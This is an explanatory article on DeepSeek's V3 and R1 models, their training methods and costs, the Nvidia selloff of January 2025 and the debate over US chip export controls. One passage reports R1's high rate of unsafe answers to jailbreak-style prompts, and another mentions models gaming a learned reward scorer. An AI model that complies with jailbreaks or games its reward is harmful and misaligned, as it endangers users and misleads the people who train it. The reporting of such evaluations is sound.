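# The DeepSeek R1 shock of January 2025 and the US–China AI race debate

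## How DeepSeek built V3 and R1 under US chip restrictions

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China. It released a language model called V3 in December 2024 and another, R1, which it had built on V3, in January 2025. Both performed nearly as well as the leading American models of the time, and DeepSeek said V3's final training run cost $5.576 million, a small sum by the industry's standards. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia, the American designer of most of the chips that AI companies use, lost more market value than any US company had ever lost in a day. People then argued over whether the United States was in a race with China and whether its limits on chip sales to China were working. Much of that argument depends on which chips DeepSeek had and what its engineers did with them.

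### The company and the chip rules

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI in its trading. High-Flyer bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before any US restriction applied to them, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. It spun DeepSeek off in May 2023 and funded it alone because outside investors saw no business model in it. The two companies still shared staff and chips in early 2025.

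The A100 is a graphics processor, or GPU, a chip that does very many multiplications at once. Training a large model takes thousands of them working together, so both their calculation speed and the speed at which they exchange data matter. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, announced the first US rule restricting chips on both measures in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), along with limits on supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. A chip needed a licence for sale to China if it reached both a "total processing performance" of 4,800 and a transfer rate to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second, counting traffic in both directions. Total processing performance is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Officials would presume denial of most licence applications,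 according to the law firm Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The rule covered the A100 and its faster successor, the H100.

US export rules initially restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia could comply by reducing either one. For China, it made the H800, which had the H100's full computing power but slower links.

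A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the transfer-rate test. A performance score of 4,800 was now enough to restrict a chip, so the ban covered the H800. The rule, with an effective date of 16 November 2023, also added a test of "performance density", which is performance divided by the chip's area. The law firm Hughes Hubbard explained that without this test, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from more, smaller chips.

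The new thresholds came in two tiers. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, the upper tier covered any chip with performance of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. The lower tier, according to Export Compliance Daily, covered chips with performance from 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or performance from 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. A chip below both 2,400 in performance and 3.2 in density fell outside both tiers, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay outside the limits. None of the thresholds restricted memory, and the H20 has more and faster memory than the H100. This helps with running a finished model, because the chip then spends much of its time fetching data from memory. By January 2025, the H20 was the only one of these chips that Nvidia could still sell to Chinese AI companies.

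| Chip | Compared with the H100 | Legal to sell to China, late 2022 to late 2023 | Legal from late 2023 to January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Older and slower | No | No |
| H100 | | No | No |
| H800 | Same calculating power, slower links | Yes | No |
| H20 | Much less calculating power, more and faster memory | Not yet on sale | Yes |

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The slow links between them shaped a good part of its engineering.

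### How V3 works

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, by far the longest stage, the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and the training program changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in under two months, using 2.664 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour).

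V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion (5.5 percent) to process each token. This design is called a "mixture of experts". In nearly all of V3's 61 layers, the main block of calculation consists of 257 small networks, the experts. One expert handles every token. A router scores how well each of the other 256 fits the token, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. V3 can therefore store what it has learned in all 671 billion parameters, while each token requires calculation with only 37 billion. Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest open model DeepSeek compared V3 with, used all of its 405 billion parameters on every token, and V3's base version still beat it on most tests.

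A router can send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the chips holding the others idle. Engineers usually add a penalty for imbalance during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which eight experts the router picks. After every training step, the program slightly lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. In a trial on a model with 229 billion parameters, the change raised the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 70.7 to 74.5, though one general-knowledge score fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

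The next saving is in attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens. To avoid repeating calculations, a model keeps a record of every earlier token in memory, and this record grows large in long conversations. With V3's dimensions, the textbook method would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 instead stores a compressed summary of 576 numbers and reconstructs the rest when needed. Patel and colleagues put the reduction at about 93.3 percent, somewhat less than those dimensions imply, probably because their baseline already trimmed the record in other ways. The smaller record lets one chip serve many more users at once.

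DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers where 16 bits were common, which in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits cover a narrow range of values, so one extreme value can force the others to be rounded crudely. To limit this, DeepSeek scaled numbers in small groups, 128 at a time for the data passing through the model, so that an extreme value affected only its own group. Nvidia's hardware also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, which in one test produced errors of nearly 2 percent. To reduce these errors, the engineers had the chip move the running total into a 32-bit register after every 128 products. They kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. On two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of that of 16-bit training. American labs had trained in 8 bits for some time, according to Patel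 and colleagues, so the novelty lay more in publishing a working method at this scale.

V3's mixture-of-experts design made the slow links between chips a bigger problem. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight machines, so each token's data had to travel to the chips holding its eight experts and back. Without further changes, the chips would have spent about as much time on communication as on calculation.

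The main remedy was a schedule called DualPipe. It cuts the work into pieces and runs two batches side by side, so that the chips calculate on one batch while the other's data is in transit. DeepSeek also reduced the traffic between machines by letting the router send each token to at most four of them. Machines exchange data over a network called InfiniBand at 50 gigabytes per second, while chips within a machine use Nvidia's NVLink, which runs at 160. A token's data crosses InfiniBand to each chosen machine, and NVLink passes it on to the right chips there. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on every H800, about 15 percent, to manage all this communication.

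Of the techniques described so far, the overlapping and the routing limit reduced the load on the links between chips the most. The 8-bit format also helped by shrinking the data DeepSeek sent to the experts. So did careful use of memory, which let the engineers avoid splitting single multiplications across several chips, a common method that sends heavy traffic over NVLink. The compressed attention record saves memory but does little for the links. The export rule had slowed NVLink, but InfiniBand is the slower connection in H100 clusters too, so some of DeepSeek's work would have helped on unrestricted chips. This bears on the later dispute about whether scarcity made the company efficient.

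V3's scores in December 2024 matched those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's ordinary chat models. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it scored 90.2, against 74.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78.3 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude scored higher than V3 at repairing real software (50.8 to 42.0), and GPT-4o scored higher on short factual questions (38.2 to 24.9). The comparison used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which Patel and colleagues thought made the match less surprising because the computation needed for a given level of ability was falling several-fold each year.

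### How R1 learned to reason

OpenAI had introduced a different way to improve models in September 2024 with o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI did not publish its method, but DeepSeek published its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

The method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring kind more likely. DeepSeek began with V3's base version and gave it no worked examples of reasoning, only an instruction to write its reasoning before its answer. It chose problems with checkable answers so that a simple program could score them. For mathematics, the program compared the final answer with the known one, and for code it ran tests. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for following the format. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to score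 answers because, in long training runs, a model tends to find answers that such a network scores highly but that aren't good.

A score of 1 means little until one knows how hard the question was. Many methods estimate this with an additional network about as large as the model under training, which is expensive. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization, has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with each other. Each answer's "advantage" is

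A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers a question 16 times and gets it right 4 times. The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers it for the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages and with a cap on how far each step can go. If the model had been right 12 times, each right answer would have an advantage of only +0.58, so training reinforces right answers more strongly when they are rare. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, their rewards are equal and provide no training signal.

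DeepSeek named the result R1-Zero and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The peer-reviewed paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports that the share of correct answers rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent during training. The first version of the paper, in January 2025, gave the final score as 71.0 percent. Taking the model's most common answer from many attempts at each problem gave a score of 86.7 percent.

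R1-Zero's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek had not rewarded length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent as the model revisited earlier steps more often. DeepSeek highlighted one passage in which R1-Zero interrupts its reasoning with the words "aha moment".

As a product, though, R1-Zero was poor. It mixed Chinese and English in one answer, it was hard to read, and it followed instructions badly. R1 itself came out of a longer process with four stages:

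1. DeepSeek collected a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and V3 rewrite them in a readable, conversational style, and trained V3's base version to imitate them. Instruction-following improved sharply, but the AIME score dropped to 59.0.
2. A round of reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with a small extra reward for staying in one language, brought the AIME score back to 74.0.
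3. The model from that round generated many new solutions. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 good ones, added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and retrained V3's base version on the whole set. AIME: 78.1.
4. A last round of reinforcement learning mixed checkable problems with ratings for helpfulness and safety. The AIME score edged up to 79.8, while the score on a test of general chat quality jumped from 62.1 to 87.6.

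R1's chatty first-person reasoning comes largely from the rewriting in the first stage. DeepSeek cautioned that this style reflects its engineers' choices and might lead users to trust the model more than they should. The company had also tried scoring every step of the reasoning and searching through possible continuations as chess and Go programs do, but had given up on both of these well-known alternatives.

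### R1 against o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1. It took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because OpenAI's service was hard to reach from mainland China.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
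| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

These scores are from early 2025, and later models score far higher than either R1 or o1. At the time, they supported the claim that R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming, where the gaps are too small to mean much. Elsewhere o1 was ahead, and well ahead on factual recall. Patel and colleagues complained that DeepSeek had left out benchmarks on which R1 did not lead. That seems too harsh, given that o1 leads on five of the nine rows above. They were more convincing when they pointed out that OpenAI had already shown much higher results from its next model, o3, and that Google had released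 a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1, which attracted little notice.

The 2025 AIME was a fairer test because its problems did not exist when DeepSeek trained R1. R1 averaged 11.3 out of 15 and o1 averaged 12.0, so R1's mathematical ability was real, though slightly below o1's. R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or calculator, and it sometimes reasoned at length about trivial questions. It was also much easier to misuse than o1. In a later version of *DeepSeek-R1*, the company reported that when testers put harmful questions in prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, R1 on its own gave unsafe answers 85.9 percent of the time, compared with 12.1 percent for o1. A filter on DeepSeek's own service cut R1's rate to 4.3 percent, but people who run the model themselves have no such filter unless they build one.

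### What users got

R1 was free to use on DeepSeek's website and phone app, while OpenAI reserved o1 for paying customers. Patel and colleagues wrote that by the end of January, DeepSeek's daily traffic exceeded that of Google's Gemini. R1 also displayed its whole chain of reasoning as it worked. OpenAI showed o1's users only a summary, so R1 gave many people their first view of a reasoning model trying an approach, finding an error and starting again.

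DeepSeek also published R1's weights (its trained parameters) for anyone to download and run, under a licence that permits commercial use and modification. Meta and the French company Mistral had released open-weight models before. The Chinese company Alibaba already offered an open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 50.0 on the 2024 AIME, but no open model before R1 had matched o1.

DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside R1, made by distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. It trained existing open models from Alibaba and Meta on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 on the 2024 AIME, where GPT-4o had scored 9.3. On the same test, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0 when trained by reinforcement learning alone and 72.6 when trained by distillation from R1. Copying a strong reasoner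 took far less computing power than producing one, but DeepSeek wrote that moving past the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

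## What the training cost figures covered and why Nvidia's shares fell

DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for V3 covers one training run, at an assumed rental price for the chips. In January 2025 many people took it as the cost of catching up with American AI and compared it with the billions of dollars American companies were raising. Some investors also concluded that AI companies would soon need fewer chips.

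### The price of the final runs

DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800 chips took 3.7 days, or about 180,000 GPU-hours, to process each trillion tokens of text, so 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Training the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, took 5,000. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* prices all of this at $2 per GPU-hour. The table also gives the equivalent figures for R1, which DeepSeek published eight months after releasing the model.

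| Training stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

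DeepSeek itself described the V3 total as "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". (An ablation removes one part of a design to see how much that part contributes.) V3's post-training also used the outputs of an internal reasoning model from the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours counted for post-training are too few to have covered that model's training as well. The rent is also notional, because DeepSeek did not rent the servers, as the trade publication DatacenterDynamics pointed out.

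Is the number of hours believable? A common rule puts the arithmetic in a training run at 6 × active parameters × tokens. For each token, every active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the program works out how to adjust it. For V3 the rule gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

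That works out to about 343 trillion operations per second on each chip over 2.664 million GPU-hours. An H800 can in theory do nearly three times as many in 16-bit arithmetic and nearly six times as many in 8-bit, so DeepSeek's figure doesn't depend on extraordinary engineering.

William Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, reached a similar result by another route in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025). He calculated from the dimensions of V3's layers that training took 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 2.5 million GPU-hours. His cost estimate was only $2.9 million because he assumed that a chip costs $10,000 a year, or $1.14 an hour. The match in hours is looser than it looks because Press counts a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, where the usual rule counts two. He also assumed that V3 did most of its training on passages of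 32,000 tokens, but DeepSeek lengthened the passages to that size only in the 119,000-hour stage. Still, both calculations come within a small factor of DeepSeek's number, so a hidden supercomputer isn't needed to explain it. Anyone can measure the model from its published weights, but the token count is a weak point because only DeepSeek knows how much text it used.

### R1's missing number

DeepSeek's first R1 paper, in January 2025, gave no training cost. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis thought this was because disclosing how much computing power R1 had used would have shown that DeepSeek had more chips than its public story suggested. They wrote that R1 had needed a great deal of computing power, especially to generate its training examples.

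*Nature* published R1's training cost in September 2025, in the peer-reviewed version of the paper. It was $294,000, about a twentieth of V3's. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero trained for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80 on "64*8" H800s. Some reports give the number of chips as 648, apparently because the multiplication sign dropped out. The correct number is 512, because 512 chips running for 198 hours makes the 101,000 GPU-hours in DeepSeek's table, while 648 chips would make 128,000.

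The final runs used a quarter of the cluster DeepSeek had described in its V3 report, and generating the examples took 5,000 GPU-hours, the smallest item listed. If the disclosure is accurate, Patel and colleagues were wrong. The account is DeepSeek's own, but it is reasonably plausible. R1-Zero's training had 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or 5.3 million answers, which leaves 69 seconds of one chip's time per answer. A chip serving many requests at once can write thousands of tokens in that time. Like V3's cost figure, R1's is incomplete. DeepSeek mentions preparatory experiments on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model but gives no cost for them. R1's figure also excludes the cost of training V3's base version, from which R1 started. Together, the final runs for the two models cost about $5.87 million.

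### What DeepSeek spent in total

Patel and colleagues compared quoting the headline figure to quoting one line of a product's bill of materials as its total cost. For example, a team took several months to develop the compressed attention record that makes V3 cheap to run. DeepSeek had about 150 employees and reportedly offered some recruits more than $1.3 million. They added that Anthropic spent tens of millions training a model, and would have had no reason to raise billions from Google and Amazon if that had been its only cost.

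SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, in servers costing about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million in operating costs. The server figure works out to $32,000 per chip, including the chip itself. At that price, the 2,048 chips used to train V3 would have cost about $66 million to buy, twelve times the assumed cost of renting them for the training run.

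The estimate is uncertain because it may include chips that hadn't yet arrived. According to Patel and colleagues, about 10,000 of the chips were H800s and 10,000 were H100s, so the remaining 30,000 or so must be mostly H20s. But they also wrote that DeepSeek had H20s on order, and it isn't clear how many had been delivered. The two companies also used the chips for trading and for serving customers, not only for training. The numbers rest on SemiAnalysis's own model of chip supply. SemiAnalysis sells that model and the full version of its DeepSeek analysis, so it benefits when the public account looks wrong and readers must pay for the correct one. Its firmest claim was more modest, that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history, and $500 million is some 90 times the V3 figure.

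None of this makes the $5.576 million figure false, and comparing DeepSeek's $1.6 billion with the cost of an American company's single training run would be just as misleading. A fair comparison is between final runs, and the best-known attempt at one came from a competitor.

### Was V3 unusually cheap?

Days after the selloff, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was about as cheap as anyone should have expected. He had published a case for stricter chip controls a few weeks earlier, and both that case and Anthropic's fundraising would have suffered if officials and investors had decided that frontier AI could be built for only a few million dollars.

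Amodei guessed that better methods and hardware were cutting the cost of training a model to a given level of ability about fourfold a year. By his account, the leading American models were seven to ten months older than V3, so he expected a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet to cost a third or a quarter as much to train by the time V3 was released. He thought V3 was somewhat worse than Sonnet, by an amount equivalent to halving the training budget. With both the fourfold saving and that halving, a V3 trained for an eighth of Sonnet's cost would have been on trend.

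Amodei wouldn't give Sonnet's cost beyond "a few $10M's". Suppose it was $30 million. An eighth of that is $3.75 million, and DeepSeek spent $5.576 million, so V3 was a little more expensive than the trend predicts. But the result is sensitive to each assumption:

- Without the discount for quality, the trend predicts $7.5 million, and V3 beat it.
- With the discount but only nine months of progress, the prediction is about $5.3 million, almost exactly what DeepSeek reported.
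- If Sonnet cost more than about $45 million, V3 beat the trend even on Amodei's full factor of eight.

The discount is the most doubtful part. *Anthropic CEO*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, objects that the Sonnet that beat V3 at coding was a later, improved version. Amodei dated the comparison from the original, which makes DeepSeek's lag look longer. A fair reading is that V3 was near the trend, perhaps ahead of it, and that its final run was about five times cheaper than a comparable American one, not hundreds of times. Amodei conceded that DeepSeek's engineering was innovative and that the company was the first in China to lead in showing the expected fall in cost.

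He was also closer than SemiAnalysis on the cost of R1. He wrote that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million still brought huge gains, and that producing R1 from V3 had probably been very cheap. DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 falls within that range.

Amodei repeated SemiAnalysis's estimate that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, put their cost at around $1 billion, and guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many. He said he couldn't be certain of the estimate, and his repeating it isn't independent support.

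### The distillation charge

The cost may also have been low because DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models, which would mean that OpenAI had paid for part of the work. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in late January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation, but it did not publish the evidence. Patel and colleagues also wrote that some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models, whose terms of service forbid using outputs this way. Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek had distilled them.

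DeepSeek responded in the supplement to its *Nature* paper that V3's base version was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it had not deliberately added OpenAI-generated text during the last phase of pretraining. It acknowledged that many web pages contain such text, so the model may have learned from some of it indirectly. Outsiders can't check this because DeepSeek has not released the training data.

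The distillation charge would matter more for V3's general abilities than for R1's reasoning, because o1's full chains of reasoning were hidden, so DeepSeek could not copy them, and R1-Zero learned from its own attempts. Distillation also would not reduce the GPU-hours in the table, because a chip takes as long to process text generated by another model as it does any other text. It can, however, improve the model trained in a given number of GPU-hours and save a company the expense of producing good examples itself.

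American companies made much more specific accusations in 2026. In February, Anthropic said it had traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Rowe, 2026, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*). It blamed DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

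On 8 September, the National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of systematically extracting the abilities of American models, according to AFP's *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026). The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The next day, China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on it, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling OpenAI's models on a wide scale, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

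Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the Chinese companies they accuse of distillation, and those companies have an interest in denying the accusations. Chinese officials defend distillation as a technique, but the American complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms of service. Nobody disputes the technique itself, which DeepSeek also used to make smaller models from its own R1. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* noted that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributed to China's AI sector as a whole. They also don't establish how DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 in 2024.

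### 27 January 2025

Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent that Monday, a loss in market value of $589 billion according to Bloomberg and $593 billion according to Reuters. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 3.1 percent and the broader S&P 500 fell 1.5 percent, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which gives more weight to older industries, rose slightly. Investors were selling shares in companies that supplied the AI boom, and most other shares held their value.

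Nvidia's share price reflected expected future profits, which depended on a few very rich customers continuing to buy more chips every year. Investors who sold reasoned that if DeepSeek could match those customers' models for $6 million, and had published its methods, the customers would copy it and cut their orders. These sellers mistook the cost of the final training run for the total cost, and they assumed that a company that can train the same model for less will keep the money it saves.

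The cost figure that frightened investors on 27 January was already a month old. DeepSeek had published it with V3 on 26 December and released R1 on 20 January, but R1's paper gave no cost figure. Patel and colleagues complained that they had been writing about the company for months.

Nvidia's shares most likely fell after R1's release rather than V3's because R1 drew more attention. V3 came out during the holidays as a technical report and a chatbot that resembled existing ones. R1 was free, and its app climbed to the top of Apple's American download chart over the weekend before the selloff. Amodei suspected that much of the interest came from R1's visible chain of reasoning. R1 also matched a type of model that OpenAI had introduced only four months earlier, which made the American lead look short, and press accounts attributed V3's $6 million training cost to R1. Nobody can tell from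 one day's trading how much each factor mattered, but they all concern when investors noticed DeepSeek, and none required new information about how many chips AI needs.

### Cheaper models and the demand for chips

People who thought the selloff was a mistake often cited the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because cheaper power was put to many new uses. More efficient AI could increase demand for chips in the same way, but only if usage grows enough. If a new method cuts the chips needed for a task to a quarter, total demand rises only if people do more than four times as much, and falls if they do less.

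Amodei expected companies to put the efficiency gains into better models. He argued that if a company could get a $10 million model for $5 million, it would still spend $10 million or more, because a more capable model is worth so much. He called Nvidia's fall "baffling". Patel and colleagues thought the Jevons argument was overhyped but closer to the truth than the sellers' view, and reported that DeepSeek's models had already pushed up prices for H100s and the newer H200s. R1 was also a reason to expect more demand for chips, since a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers.

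Nvidia's sales since then are the obvious test. In the quarter to October 2024, the last one reported before the selloff, its revenue was $35.08 billion, according to AlphaStreet's *NVDA Earnings*. A year later Nvidia reported $57.0 billion, of which $51.2 billion came from data centers, where AI companies run their chips. For the quarter to October 2026 it reported $115.8 billion, more than three times the figure two years earlier, with $107.6 billion from data centers.

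The prediction that cheap training would shrink Nvidia's business was therefore wrong, at least over this period. The sales figures are consistent with the Jevons argument but can't prove it. AI companies might have bought as many chips, or more, if DeepSeek had never published anything, and revenue also depends on the price of each chip. Amodei's version requires less evidence because it claims only that companies kept spending because they wanted more capable models, and that efficiency did not stop them.

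On 4 December 2026 Nvidia said it would file its full quarterly accounts late because of "material weaknesses" in its financial controls, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, was reportedly looking into its accounting. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, took Nvidia's notice to mean that the weaknesses had not led to any misstatement. Even if the latest figures do contain an error, it would have to be very large to turn the tripling they show into a decline.

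Nvidia's share price has not followed its sales. Ma (2026) reported in *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* that the shares closed at $125.53 on 20 November 2026, after reports of the accounting inquiry, in their steepest one-day fall since January 2025. That was about 6 percent above their close on the day of the DeepSeek selloff. Someone who had sold in January 2025 and stayed out would have missed little by then, because Nvidia's troubles with regulators had pushed the price down. AI companies were still buying chips.

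## Whether the episode counted for or against export controls

If AI companies want more chips no matter how efficient their models become, withholding chips from China could matter a great deal. But DeepSeek had come close to the American frontier after more than two years of US restrictions on chip sales. Opponents of the controls took this as proof that the policy had failed, while Amodei saw it as a reason to tighten them.

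### The case against the controls

The simplest objection to the controls was that they were supposed to hold back China's best AI, and R1 had appeared anyway. Some critics thought they had even helped Chinese developers. Caiwei Chen wrote in *MIT Technology Review* on 24 January 2025 that sanctions appeared to be pushing companies such as DeepSeek to put efficiency first. DeepSeek's work to cope with the slow links between its H800 chips lends this some support, but V3's compressed attention record and mixture-of-experts design would have saved money on any chip.

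At the Computex trade show in Taipei in May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years, and that the controls had given Chinese chipmakers the motivation and government support to develop faster. On this view, when Nvidia can't sell chips in China, customers there buy from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. Huawei puts the money into better chips, and Chinese programmers learn to write software for them. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) describes Huang as once among the most vocal advocates in Washington of continued sales to China. Nvidia stood to earn a lot from those sales, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

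Supporters of export controls quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as proof that the controls hurt. In July 2024 he told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr that money had never been the company's problem, but that the bans on advanced chips were. He said this six months before R1, so he wasn't reacting to the argument it started, and he had no obvious reason to flatter American policy. Critics can answer that his engineers then built V3 and R1 anyway.

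### Amodei's case for them

Amodei argued that DeepSeek had the chips it needed because the rules had been too loose when it bought them. Nvidia had probably shipped the H800s before the October 2023 ban, and the H20s were still legal, which he thought was a mistake. Any H100s must have been smuggled. He took this mix of chips as a sign that the controls were adapting, since without them all of DeepSeek's chips would have been H100s.

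He also denied that scarcity had made DeepSeek inventive. He thought the company was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals and that its engineers were simply very talented. This undercuts the argument that the controls backfired by forcing DeepSeek to innovate, but it also weakens the argument that they were already working. If DeepSeek was hardly short of chips, the controls had not yet held it back much, and Liang's complaint was more about the future than the present.

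Amodei's main argument was that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting the millions of chips he expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need. He thought such AI would cost tens of billions of dollars and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have enough chips to build it. If China did too, the world would be what he called bipolar, with such AI in both countries. He feared that China could then direct more talent and money to military uses and, with its large industrial base, take a commanding lead. If China couldn't get the chips, the world would be unipolar, at least for a while, and only the US and its allies would have such AI. He thought this temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI.

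More efficient methods didn't change this, he argued, because they make every chip more productive. Suppose one side has 1 million chips and the other 50,000, and a new method makes each chip four times as productive. The larger side gains the equivalent of 3 million chips and the smaller side 150,000, so the ratio between them stays at twenty to one.

The argument's weakness is that a ratio doesn't determine how soon the smaller side reaches a given level of ability. If the cost of reaching that level keeps falling, a country with fewer chips will still reach it, but later. Lennart Heim, then at the research institute RAND, took roughly this middle position in January 2025. He expected the controls to slow Chinese companies without stopping them. He thought that chips bought earlier would delay the effect, and that a shortage would limit experiments and the number of customers a company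 could serve before it prevented any single training run.

The size of the delay can be estimated. Take Amodei's guess that the cost of a given ability falls fourfold a year, and suppose a Chinese company has 1/k of its rival's computing power. It then reaches the same ability later by

delay in years = log k / log 4

With half the computing power, the delay is six months; with a third, about nine and a half; and with a tenth, about twenty. The formula assumes that both sides have equally good methods. It also understates the delay for a company stuck with old chips, because part of the yearly saving comes from new hardware.

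### What one model could decide

A talented company would build a strong model like V3 if the controls were useless, but also if they worked slowly and the company had bought chips before the ban. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that the 2022 rule allowed, so V3 is better evidence about the gap in that rule than about the later rule that closed it.

The two sides did disagree about what would happen as those chips aged. Opponents expected Chinese companies to keep up by getting more out of old chips or switching to Chinese ones. Amodei expected the American lead in chips to grow greatly with the next generation of American clusters. He doubted that smuggling could make up the difference, and wrote that China's chips would not compete with American ones any time soon. By December 2026 there was evidence on each point, but US policy had changed direction several times in the meantime.

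### Chip policy from April 2025 to November 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the sales. Three months later the administration promised to grant licences. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. The Commerce Department made licences for it possible in January 2026. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100, with more and faster memory, and more than six times the computing power of the H20, which Amodei had wanted to ban.

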